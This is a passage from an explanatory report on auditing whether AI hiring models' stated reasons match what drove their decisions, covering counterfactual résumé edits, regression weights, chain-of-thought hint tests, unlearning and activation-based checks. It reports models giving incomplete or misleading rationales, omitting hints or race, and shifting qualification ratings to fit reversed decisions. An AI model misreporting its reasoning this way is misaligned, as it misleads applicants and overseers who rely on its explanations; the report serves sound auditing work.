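Suppose the firm's model scores 0.30 because its reasons raise observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%. Over 100 predictions, the reasons correct 6 more errors than they introduce. They might correct 6 and introduce none, or correct 10 and introduce 4. Observers are still wrong 14 times. The score is some evidence that the model's reasons are generally informative, but a reader can't tell from the reason "no experience managing people" whether it is one of the helpful ones.

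The published scores may also overstate how much a one-line reason helps an observer. The models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had to write a detailed assessment and list the most important factors, and the Qwen models' explanations averaged 135 words. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when a model reported high confidence in its answer, but by only 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. If the applicant's case was borderline, her reason was probably less useful than the average suggests.

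Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model could run the edited case instead of predicting the result. The firm can do this, so it learns more about this rejection by editing the applicant's résumé than from a general score. The applicant has no access to the model, so she has to rely on the stated reason to guess what would improve her chances.

The firm can still use the same idea on her particular reason, by looking at how the model treated applicants who resemble her. Suppose it finds four with about nine years of support work and runs each résumé several times:

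| Similar applicant | Prediction from her stated reason | Model's usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Has managed people, has a long gap | Advance | Reject |
| Has managed people, no gap | Advance | Advance |
| Has not managed people, no gap | Reject | Advance |
| Has not managed people, has a long gap | Reject | Reject |

The reason the model stated for her decision predicts two of the four decisions, while the gap in her résumé predicts all four. Those applicants will differ from her in other ways too, so the firm should then remove the gap from her résumé and run the model again.

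## Does the model apply its stated reasons consistently across applicants?

If the model rejected the team lead applicant because she had never managed people, the same lack should count against everyone else who applied for the post. The firm can check this without editing a résumé or running the model again, because it already has every application, decision and stated reason on file:

1. Reduce each rationale to the criterion it states. "No experience managing people" becomes "has managed people: yes or no".
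2. Check every applicant for the post against that criterion, whatever reason the model gave for them.
3. Count the applicants who fail it and advanced anyway.
4. Read those applicants' files for a strength that could have made up for the lack.

Whoever does the second step should not see the decisions. A person who knows that an applicant advanced may be more likely to count "coordinated the evening shift" as management.

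Here are eight invented applicants for the post. The first is the woman whose rejection the firm is checking.

| Applicant | Has managed people | Years in support | Longest gap | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 9 | 14 months | Reject | No experience managing people |
| 2 | No | 17 | None | Advance | Long experience makes up for not having managed |
| 3 | No | 8 | None | Advance | Strong support record, ready to step up |
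| 4 | Yes | 7 | None | Advance | Has led a team |
| 5 | Yes | 10 | 2 months | Advance | Has led a team |
| 6 | Yes | 6 | 11 months | Reject | Limited support experience |
| 7 | Yes | 9 | 16 months | Reject | Does not know the ticketing software |
| 8 | No | 3 | None | Reject | Limited support experience |

Applicants 2 and 3 have never managed anyone either, so management experience is not a strict requirement, but it could still have been a factor. Applicant 2 has nearly twice as many years in support as applicant 1, which might reasonably outweigh a lack of management experience.

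Applicant 3 has no such strength and a year less experience than applicant 1. Yet the model treated applicant 3's lack of management experience as room to grow and rejected applicant 1 for the same lack. The visible difference between them is applicant 1's long employment gap. The model also rejected the other two applicants with long gaps, although both had managed people.

This is a reason to investigate, but not proof. Applicant 3 may have written a better résumé, or may have been lucky, since decisions can change between runs. The firm should run both résumés again before concluding anything from one exception.

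### Who decides whether an applicant meets the criterion

The audit by Roy and colleagues suggests that it would be a mistake for the firm to skip the second step and use the model's own ratings of each applicant's qualifications. They wrote a résumé for each of 14 jobs and removed the evidence for up to three qualifications the job description required. Four open models then rated each qualification as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals, while MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%.

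The decisions did not reliably follow the job requirements either. When the résumé lacked three required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the candidate less often in 12 of the 14 jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra did so in only 2. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time. If MiniMax-M3 rejected another applicant for lacking one of those qualifications, she could fairly object that it had shortlisted a candidate who lacked all three. However, the résumés were artificial, and a model may have inferred a missing skill from the rest of the candidate's career.

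A model's ratings can also shift to match its decision. Roy and colleagues compared each model's output before and after someone asked it to change the outcome. In all 93 cases where the decision reversed, the new justification had a problem that the original did not, such as a qualification that went from "not met" to "met" although the résumé had not changed. This happened in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. If ratings follow decisions like this, a very inconsistent model could look consistent when its ratings are checked against its decisions.

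### Comparing fitted weights with stated reasons

Counting exceptions deals with one criterion at a time, while an applicant usually has several strengths and weaknesses. With a few hundred records, the firm can estimate how much each feature counted when the others stayed the same. The usual method is logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{advance})}{P(\text{reject})} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, x_f$$

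Here $x_f$ is the applicant's value on feature $f$, such as 1 for a long gap and 0 for none, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that best fits the past decisions. Suppose the firm fits this to 600 past applicants for the post and gets these results:

| Defect | Weight | Odds of advancing multiplied by | Share of rejected applicants with the defect whose rationale cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management experience | −0.5 | 0.61 | 70% |
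| Gap of more than six months | −2.0 | 0.14 | 4% |
| Does not know the ticketing software | −0.4 | 0.67 | 35% |

An applicant who would otherwise have an 80% chance of advancing has a 71% chance without management experience and a 35% chance with a long gap. The rationales make the missing experience seem more important than the gap. For the woman in the example, who has both problems, the gap contributes four times as much to the rejection as the missing experience on this scale.

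The last column counts only applicants who have the defect, because a simple count of citations could understate a requirement's importance. A work permit, for example, might be essential but rarely appear in a rationale, since nearly every applicant has one.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) made this comparison using invented choices. In one set, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and named the attribute that had mattered most. The other sets concerned public policies and software. For each of four models, with and without extended reasoning, the researchers fitted a regression to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 new ones.

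The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. But the models named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. Extended reasoning raised this figure on all three topics for three of the models and lowered it on all three for the fourth, Ministral-3-14B.

The 61% agreement probably understates how well the models did. When a regression predicted the option a model didn't choose, its main attribute favoured that option, while the model would normally name something in favour of its own choice, so the two could hardly ever match. Such cases were about a fifth of the total, and without them the agreement would be about three-quarters.

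Some of the remaining disagreement came from close calls. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, the attribute the models named differed from the regression's top attribute 42% of the time, compared with 11% where the top attribute was furthest ahead. If an applicant has two almost equally serious defects, a rationale that mentions only the second is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason was not the real one.

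A regression can also be wrong, so the researchers tested it against the models' own reports in 314 cases where the two pointed to different attributes. They removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute the regression had identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was more accurate, but the named attributes often had some influence, which suggests that many of the stated reasons were incomplete rather than wrong.

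### Weights in hiring and lending

Regression can also describe a hiring model well. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, score 10,800 invented freelancers out of ten against each of 16 project briefs. A plain weighted sum of the freelancers' features accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Having too little experience lowered a score by 2.25 points and having quite different technical skills lowered it by 0.7, while the gender or ethnicity suggested by the name had almost no average effect.

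The few explanations that Hoffmann and colleagues quote are consistent with these weights. For example, wanting part-time work on a full-time project barely counted against applicants, and the model explained that the schedule "can be adjusted during negotiations".

The invented profiles covered every combination of features, so no two features were correlated. In real applications, they can be. If people with long gaps also tend to write weaker résumés, and the firm has not coded writing quality, the regression will attribute some of the effect of weak writing to the gap. Weights fitted to real records are therefore best used to choose which edits to try.

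The same method can compare a model with human experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) fits such weights to clinical decisions by models and 25 physicians to estimate how much each decision-maker favours each of four values.

For lending, the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether each numerical feature of a loan, company or licence record would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on a prediction. They compared the answers with SHAP values, which estimate a feature's contribution by replacing features with typical values in many combinations. The answers matched the SHAP values for 25% to 57% of features on average, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% for guessing.

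However, the models predicted outcomes poorly, so there may have been little systematic use of the features to report. The question, which asked about a feature's "impact on the classification task", was also ambiguous. An answer of "positive" could mean that the feature was useful for the prediction, even if a higher value made the outcome less likely.

### Criteria that move to fit the person

People also change their criteria to suit a candidate. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen had participants assess men and women for jobs such as police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred gender had. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

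Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found something similar in six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications, which made them look unbiased to themselves and to others. An interviewer who does this may sincerely believe the reason she gives.

A language model can give a reason in one case and not apply it in a matching case. This happened with Karvonen and Marks' two identical résumés and in the driving dilemma with the genders swapped. A firm can check its records for this by counting exceptions to a stated requirement separately for each group. If management experience is required, and 20% of the men without it advance but only 8% of the women without it do, the firm is applying the requirement more strictly to women, unless other differences between the applicants explain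 the gap.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini penalised too little experience about 3% less when the applicant's name sounded Arabic, but penalised having no reputation on the platform about 6% more. These small differences nearly cancelled out, so an audit that compared only average scores would have missed them.

The wording of the reasons may also vary by group. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models the decisions made in 80 scenarios, including rejected job applications, and asked them to justify each decision. Each scenario had two versions, which differed in the person's name or another sign of their group. All eight measures of the explanations, including length, tone and reading level, differed significantly between versions.

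That result means little by itself, because the test ignored the direction of each difference and asked only whether its size was above zero. Almost any change in wording would pass. A placebo comparison between two names from the same group would have shown how much the explanations varied even when the group stayed the same. When Veldanda accounted for direction, only 4 of 25 differences were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Women received explanations 17 words longer than men did, on average. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians, though this rests on only eight scenarios. The models were also justifying decisions they had not made, so the study can't show whether the reasons were faithful.

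### When an inconsistency is innocent

A criterion can legitimately matter more in one job than in another. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, skills and experience carried more weight when the project was remote, perhaps because a client can't supervise the work as closely. The firm should therefore compare decisions only when the post, model and instructions were the same. This leaves fewer records, often too few for a regression.

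A rationale also explains one decision and shouldn't be read as a rule. A recruiter who tells a candidate that she lacks management experience doesn't mean that the firm will never promote anyone without it. An exception therefore doesn't always contradict the stated reason, because the other applicant may have compensating strengths. But the reason should still have some bearing on how the model treats other applicants. Otherwise, the applicant can't use it to judge her chances next time.

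The outcome can also depend on who else applied. If the model ranks candidates and the firm interviews the top five, applicant 3 may have advanced in a month when the other applicants were weak, and applicant 1 may have missed out in a month when they were strong. "No experience managing people" would then mean that five others had more of it. Ranking can also change how much each criterion counts. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini compare freelancers side by side, skills, gender and ethnicity all counted for more than when it scored each freelancer separately.

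A candidate with no chance of getting the job might still affect which of the others the model prefers. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) has a model choose between two nurses, one better at clinical decisions and the other at patient care, then adds a third candidate as a decoy and measures whether the model's preference between the first two shifts. People's preferences tend to shift when the decoy is clearly worse than one of the two, because that candidate then looks better by comparison. The firm should therefore record which applicants the model saw together.

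### When consistency proves little

A model's decisions can always fit its stated reasons even if those reasons didn't affect them. As in tests of prediction, this can happen when two features overlap. Suppose every applicant with a long gap also lacks management experience, and every other applicant has it. The firm will find no exceptions whichever defect the model used, and a regression can't separate the two either. The firm would need a résumé with only one of these defects, and will have to write one if no such person has applied.

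A model that gives every unsuccessful applicant the same vague reason, such as "other candidates were a closer match", will never contradict itself. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness as a kind of self-consistency and warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure with this sort of unhelpful behaviour.

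## What can be tested when the vendor's model is closed?

The team lead applicant has one decision and one sentence of explanation. The firm that rejected her has more information, but it probably doesn't have access to the model itself. It sends each résumé to a vendor's servers and gets text back, so the tests it can run depend on what the vendor lets it see and change.

### What each kind of access allows

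Each row of this table assumes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Tests it adds | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions and reasons | Comparing reasons across applicants, fitting weights to past decisions | Whether any factor caused a decision |
| Submitting edited applications | Paired-applicant audits, predicting other decisions | Whether one applicant's changed result was chance |
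| Running one application many times | Edits, repairs and placebo edits for one applicant | Effects of a few percentage points |
| Answer probabilities | Measuring small shifts, finding which input words drive the decision and the reason | What the model did with those words |
| Full reasoning text that the tester can edit | Cutting short, corrupting and resampling the reasoning | Influences the text never mentions |
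| Weights | Unlearning a reasoning step, matching reasons to internal activity, editing that activity | What much of the internal activity means |

Researchers call a test black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, and white-box if it also uses the model's weights or internal activations.

Answer probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. Suppose removing the gap from the applicant's résumé raises her chance of advancing from 2% to 6%. If the firm can only count decisions, it needs about 370 runs of each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. If the model answers without reasoning first and the vendor returns its probabilities, one run of each version is enough.

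Vendors don't always return answer probabilities. When OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were current, Microsoft listed them among the features its service did not support for reasoning models. They would also be less useful for those models, because the probability of "Reject" depends on the reasoning before it. The firm would still need to run the model many times.

### Reasoning the customer can't read or edit

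A tester needs the raw text of a model's reasoning to cut it short or corrupt it, and the large vendors withhold that text. Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, which covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, lists no setting that returns it. For several models, Anthropic's service may also refuse a request to include the internal reasoning in the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a summary available on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a summary that may be empty.

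All three vendors can send an encrypted version of the reasoning, which the customer can't read or change but passes back so that the model can continue where it left off. Anthropic's servers ignore anything a customer types into the empty field where Claude's reasoning would have appeared. The firm therefore can't insert "She managed a team of six" into the reasoning to see whether the decision changes.

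The firm can still learn whether the model did any hidden reasoning. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used, and Claude's responses contain a reasoning block, which may be empty, only when the model reasoned. The firm can also turn reasoning off in some models and compare the decisions made with and without it. Some OpenAI models allow this, as does Claude Haiku 5.5 except at its two highest effort settings, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 do not.

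A summary is useful mainly for suggesting what to test. If it mentions the applicant's gap, the firm should test whether the gap affected the decision, but the model may have considered the gap even if the summary doesn't mention it.

### The public model is not the firm's system

Pasting a résumé into the vendor's public chatbot tests a different system from the screening product the firm bought. The product may add instructions that the firm never sees, reformat the résumé, filter the answers or switch to a newer model. Such differences can have large effects. In the audit by Karvonen and Marks, adding details about the company was enough to create racial gaps in interview rates. A hospital that buys a triage tool has the same problem.

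An upgrade can also change how the model reaches a decision. According to Anthropic, a request that leaves out the thinking setting runs Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning but lets Claude Opus 5 reason before it answers. A firm that changed only the model's name in its software could start getting decisions that follow hidden reasoning, and its earlier test results might no longer apply.

Upgrading to a newer model can also rule out tests that require the full reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary.

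The firm should therefore run its tests through the product. With each decision, it should store the exact model version, the settings and as much of the prompt as the vendor will disclose. If the vendor withdraws that version, nobody outside the vendor can rerun the applicant's case. The firm could test the replacement, but the results may not hold for the version that decided the case. A buyer who expects disputes could ask for a contract that includes continued access to old versions.

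### Do tests from outside measure faithfulness?

Tests of a model's outputs might not show whether its explanations are faithful, even with unlimited runs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with one another. A model's answer and its explanation could come from different internal processes that happen to produce consistent outputs, and those processes might not even share parameters. Consistency with the model's behaviour is therefore necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

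They compare output tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours in the hope of a contradiction. A test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector. They also give an example of a flaw that stayed hidden for some time. Researchers had trained models to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise, and the models did well before anyone discovered that they could often give the right answer without seeing the premise.

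Siegel and colleagues reply that edits reveal what a decision depends on, so the disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to describe. Suppose the firm's product used one model to decide and another to write the reasons, and the second had learned from thousands of cases to name whatever had affected the decision. Its reasons would pass every edit test. Siegel and colleagues could call them faithful because they correctly report what the decisions depended on, but Parcalabescu and Frank could object that nobody had checked them against the process inside the deciding model.

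Siegel and colleagues have the stronger argument in the applicant's case, because she wants to know whether the missing experience or the gap kept her out, and editing her résumé can answer that. The objection matters more when a reason describes a process, such as "I weighed her long service against her lack of management experience". Edits could show that both factors counted, but not that the model weighed one against the other. The objection also matters when nobody has thought of the right edit, as with the missing premise.

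White-box tests try to examine more directly how a model reached its decision. On a closed model, only the vendor or an auditor it gives access to could run them. Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude, the experiments below used open models, most of them small and now old.

### Which words drive the decision and which drive the reason

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how a model uses its input when it decides with how it uses the input when it explains:

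1. Hide many random combinations of input tokens, and estimate how much each token raises or lowers the probability of the decision. This estimate is the token's Shapley value, $\phi_j$.
2. Do the same for every token of the rationale.
3. Divide each value by the sum of all the values' sizes, $\phi_j / \sum_i |\phi_i|$, so that the decision and the rationale are on the same scale. Average the results over the tokens of the rationale.
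4. Compare the two sets of contributions, $c^{D}$ for the decision and $c^{R}$ for the rationale, by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c^{D}_j\, c^{R}_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c^{D}_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c^{R}_j)^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the decision and the rationale draw on the input in the same proportions, 0 if their contributions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Here are some invented contributions for the applicant, with the tokens grouped for simplicity:

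| Part of the input | Contribution to "Reject" | Contribution to the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| The advert's request for management experience | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Nine years of support work | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fourteen-month gap | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The score is 0.43. The gap contributed most to the rejection, while the advert's request contributed most to the sentence about management. The method can hide only words that are in the text, so the request has to serve as a proxy for the missing experience.

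Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. Average scores for post-hoc rationales ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. By this measure, the models used the input quite differently when deciding than when explaining their decisions.

It is hard to know how bad that is, because nobody knows what a faithful rationale would score. A rationale has to be a grammatical sentence about the applicant, so its words may depend on parts of the input that had no bearing on the decision. A high score can also mislead. If the applicant's name drove both the rejection and the phrase "poor communication skills", the contributions would match, but the phrase would hide the reason. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, though closer to the model's workings.

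CC-SHAP needs the model's probabilities but not its weights, so a vendor could allow the test by providing the probabilities without releasing the model. The test is slow, taking about four minutes for each of the short examples. It needs about twice as many masked versions as there are tokens, so an advert and résumé totalling 1,000 tokens would need about 2,000 versions.

### Unlearning one step of the reasoning

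When a tester deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may still know the fact it contained. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the fact from the weights. They call the method FUR:

1. The model writes a chain of thought, and software splits it into sentences.
2. The researchers take one sentence and train the model for five rounds to make its content words less likely. They change only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier work suggests that models store facts.
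3. The altered model answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
4. The researchers restore the original model and repeat this for each of the other sentences.

The method counts the chain as faithful if unlearning any of its sentences changes the answer. It works only on questions that the original model answers the same way with and without reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reran the test, likewise reports separately how many cases were suitable.

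The researchers tested four small models on school science, common-sense and sports questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 29% to 44% of reasoning chains from Llama-3-8B, depending on the dataset, and for 64% to 71% of chains from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. When unlearning changed an answer, it usually also changed the model's reasoning to support a different answer.

Retraining can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers included controls. The altered models did almost as well as before on a general exam. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, 0.5% to 5% of answers changed on average. Even a small rate of accidental changes matters, because the test gives every sentence a chance to change the answer. If that chance were 4% per sentence, a chain of five sentences would have about an 18% chance of at least one accidental change. The true rate may be lower, because some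 of the other questions depended on the fact that the researchers had removed.

If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the reasoning may still have been faithful. Tutek and colleagues note that the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer. They therefore treat the share of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The test would be a poor fit for the applicant's case. "None of her jobs involved managing people" is a fact about her résumé, which the model reads each time, so there is little in the weights to unlearn. At most, the method could target background beliefs, such as "a team lead needs management experience".

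### Matching the reason to the model's internal activity

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the concepts a rationale cites were active inside the model when it decided. A helper model lists the cited concepts, and the researchers look for each one in the deciding model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. The score is the share of cited concepts they find there.

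One set of questions needed two steps. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, for example, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the model's explanation mentioned Bergman, the researchers used a tool that puts activations into words to check whether Bergman appeared at the relevant points. When the models answered correctly, the person or thing named in the explanation appeared 69% of the time for Gemma-2-27B and 48% of the time for Gemma-2-2B.

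A concept can be present without affecting the answer, so the researchers used a stronger test on two tasks, classifying news stories and classifying legal clauses. They averaged the activations for texts with a concept and for texts without it, and used the difference as a direction that represents the concept. They subtracted this direction in increasing amounts and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. When Gemma-2-9B classified texts correctly, 96% of the concepts it cited for news stories passed this test, compared with only 56% for legal clauses.

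NeuroFaith tests only for unsound rationales, not incomplete ones. If the applicant's missing experience had a small effect on the decision and her name a large one, "no experience managing people" would still get the highest score, even though it omits her name. The classification test also needs a prepared list of concepts with labelled examples of each. Bhan and colleagues warn against relying on a single score for high-stakes decisions.

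### Neutralising race inside the model

Karvonen and Marks used a similar technique to find out whether race and gender caused the gaps in their audit. They took short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, in versions that differed in the person's apparent race or gender. At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations for each group, then scaled the difference between the averages to get a direction $u$ for race and another for gender.

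They then found the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along each direction. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation $v$ to that midpoint and left the rest of it alone:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\, u_d$$

The sum covers race and gender, and $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the activation's position along direction $d$. If the average position is 3 for White candidates and −1 for Black candidates, the midpoint is 1. Activations at 2.6 and −0.4 both move to 1, so they no longer differ along that direction.

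In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to under 1 point. Mistral Small 24B, which had favoured Black candidates by 11 points, showed almost no gap afterwards. The edit had little effect on other abilities in two of the models, but it lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general exam by 3.7 points.

The edit also reduced the models' preference for candidates linked to historically Black colleges on the résumés without names, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from different texts that never relied on a college. This is their strongest evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. They acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, and they can't rule out that these played a part.

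Earlier work had been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who edited the representation of race in two small models. The edits roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

The experiment shows that race affected decisions, but it does not test those models' reasons. Karvonen and Marks edited open models and searched the reasoning of commercial ones, so they never did both to the same model. A vendor could do both by running the applicant's résumé 50 times with the race direction neutralised and 50 times without that edit, then checking the model's stated reasons. If she advanced much more often with the edit, and the reasons never mentioned race, they would be incomplete. The vendor would also need a placebo, such as an edit of the same size along a random direction, because disturbing a model's activations can itself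 change its decisions. Unlike a name swap, this test would also cover race the model inferred from a college or a neighbourhood.

### When a tool puts the model's activity into words

Siegel and colleagues warn that looking inside a model can mislead. Their warning also applies to the natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. Anthropic announced it as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text.

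The tool has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns one activation into a few phrases of English, and a reconstructor turns those phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Suppose a description contains a list of words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, the score might hardly change even if the claim were false or missing.

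A description of the screening model's activation might likewise read "fourteen-month career gap, grounds for rejection". Mentioning the gap might be enough to reconstruct the activation, whether or not the gap made the model more likely to reject the applicant.

The tool's developers found that removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones did. But the pattern was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. Made-up details also did not become rarer as training went on.

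Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments. Their objection is weaker where researchers have confirmed a description in another way. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

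The developers advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where the tool is most needed, as when a model may have a hidden objective that nobody can observe independently. Screening applicants is easier, because the hypothesis is usually about something in the application. If a description mentions the gap in an applicant's résumé, the firm can remove it and see whether the applicant advances.

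## Where do the tests disagree, and which should be believed?

A model's reasoning can fail one test of faithfulness and pass another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, December 2025) applied two other tests to chains of thought that had failed a hint test.

### One set of reasoning, three tests

The hints pointed to an answer the model had not originally chosen. In some, a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In others, it appeared in a line of metadata or was marked with black squares, like the right answers in the worked examples. A chain of thought failed if the model switched to the hinted answer without crediting the hint. The three small models in the main experiment failed in at least about 80% of these cases, whatever the task or hint.

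The researchers then replaced each failed chain with three dots, and separately made the model unlearn its steps one at a time. A chain passed either test if the answer changed. These are the results for the professor hint on school science questions:

| Model | Failed the hint test | Failed chains that passed the filler test | Failed chains that passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 233 of 292 | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
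| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 of 54 | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 175 of 179 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 120 of 174 | 15 of 120 (13%) | Not run |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55 of 84 | 31 of 55 (56%) | Not run |

The totals shrink because the unlearning test needs a model that gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and because Llama 3 8B often wrote nothing usable after a hint.

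For some models, more than half of the chains that failed one test passed another, but the rate depended heavily on the model and the hint. With the metadata hint, only 1 of Llama 3.3 70B's 471 failed chains on these questions passed the filler test. With the black squares hint, 47 of Qwen's 65 failed chains passed it.

The highest pass rates on the unlearning test may be misleading. Across all tasks and hints, Llama 3 8B passed on 94 of 122 usable chains, or 77%. When Tutek and colleagues tested the same model without hints, it passed on 29% to 44%. An answer prompted by a hint may be less stable, so that almost any retraining changes it. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used partly different questions.

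The hint test can also give different results for the same answers, because a person or model has to decide whether each chain credits the hint. In a check of 100 chains, the judging model found only 31% of those that people had marked as crediting it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only chains that contained no word from the hint, and the results barely changed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gave the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers to three classifiers and got three different rates of faithfulness. A percentage from a hint test therefore means little unless the tester also reports how they decided which chains credited the hint.

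### Is an omission just a summary?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves a huge number of operations, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the process correctly.

To look for such cases, they had the models answer each question 128 times. If the model leaves out the hint only because it is summarising, some of its other attempts should mention it. Of the $n$ attempts that gave the hinted answer, let $c$ be the number that credited the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts credits it is

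$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference for most models.

The researchers read the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but faithful@k can never fall as $k$ grows, and it rises quickly even for a model that usually omits the hint. If 10 of 100 attempts credit the hint, the score is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.84 for sixteen. The researchers accept that the measure can't show, for a single question, whether the model is summarising or only occasionally faithful, but they argue that occasional faithfulness would have produced similar curves for every hint. However, a flat curve near zero shows only that the model almost never mentions that kind of hint, not why.

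The team lead applicant receives only one reason, so if the model cites her fourteen-month gap in one run out of ten, she will probably never hear of it. The firm could still ask for the reason sixteen times and test every factor that appears.

The argument from incompleteness is weakest for attributes that should play no part in the decision. A rationale can leave out an applicant's typing speed without misleading anyone much, even if it counted slightly. If her race counted, the omission matters whether the model was saving space or could not report it, because either way the reader wrongly believes that the decision was based on her qualifications. In hiring, the hint test is therefore justified in giving some factors priority over others, although Zaman and Srivastava object to this.

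They recommend measuring and editing the influence of such factors directly when a tester can name them in advance, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender. That leaves less to disagree about. A hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence. A failure shows that the stated reasoning omits that influence, but not that the rest of it is invented.

### Influence that passes through the text

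A hint can also change a model's answer by changing its reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. In one of the study's examples, a model given a hint reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. In another, the model skipped options such as glaciers and grasslands, which it had considered without the hint.

To measure this, the researchers used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that acts directly and a part that passes through something in between. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written for that version. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

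$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model is shown the hint along with the reasoning it wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is removed but the reasoning written with it is kept. Both are averaged over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning it produced, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only that reasoning. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so more of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning.

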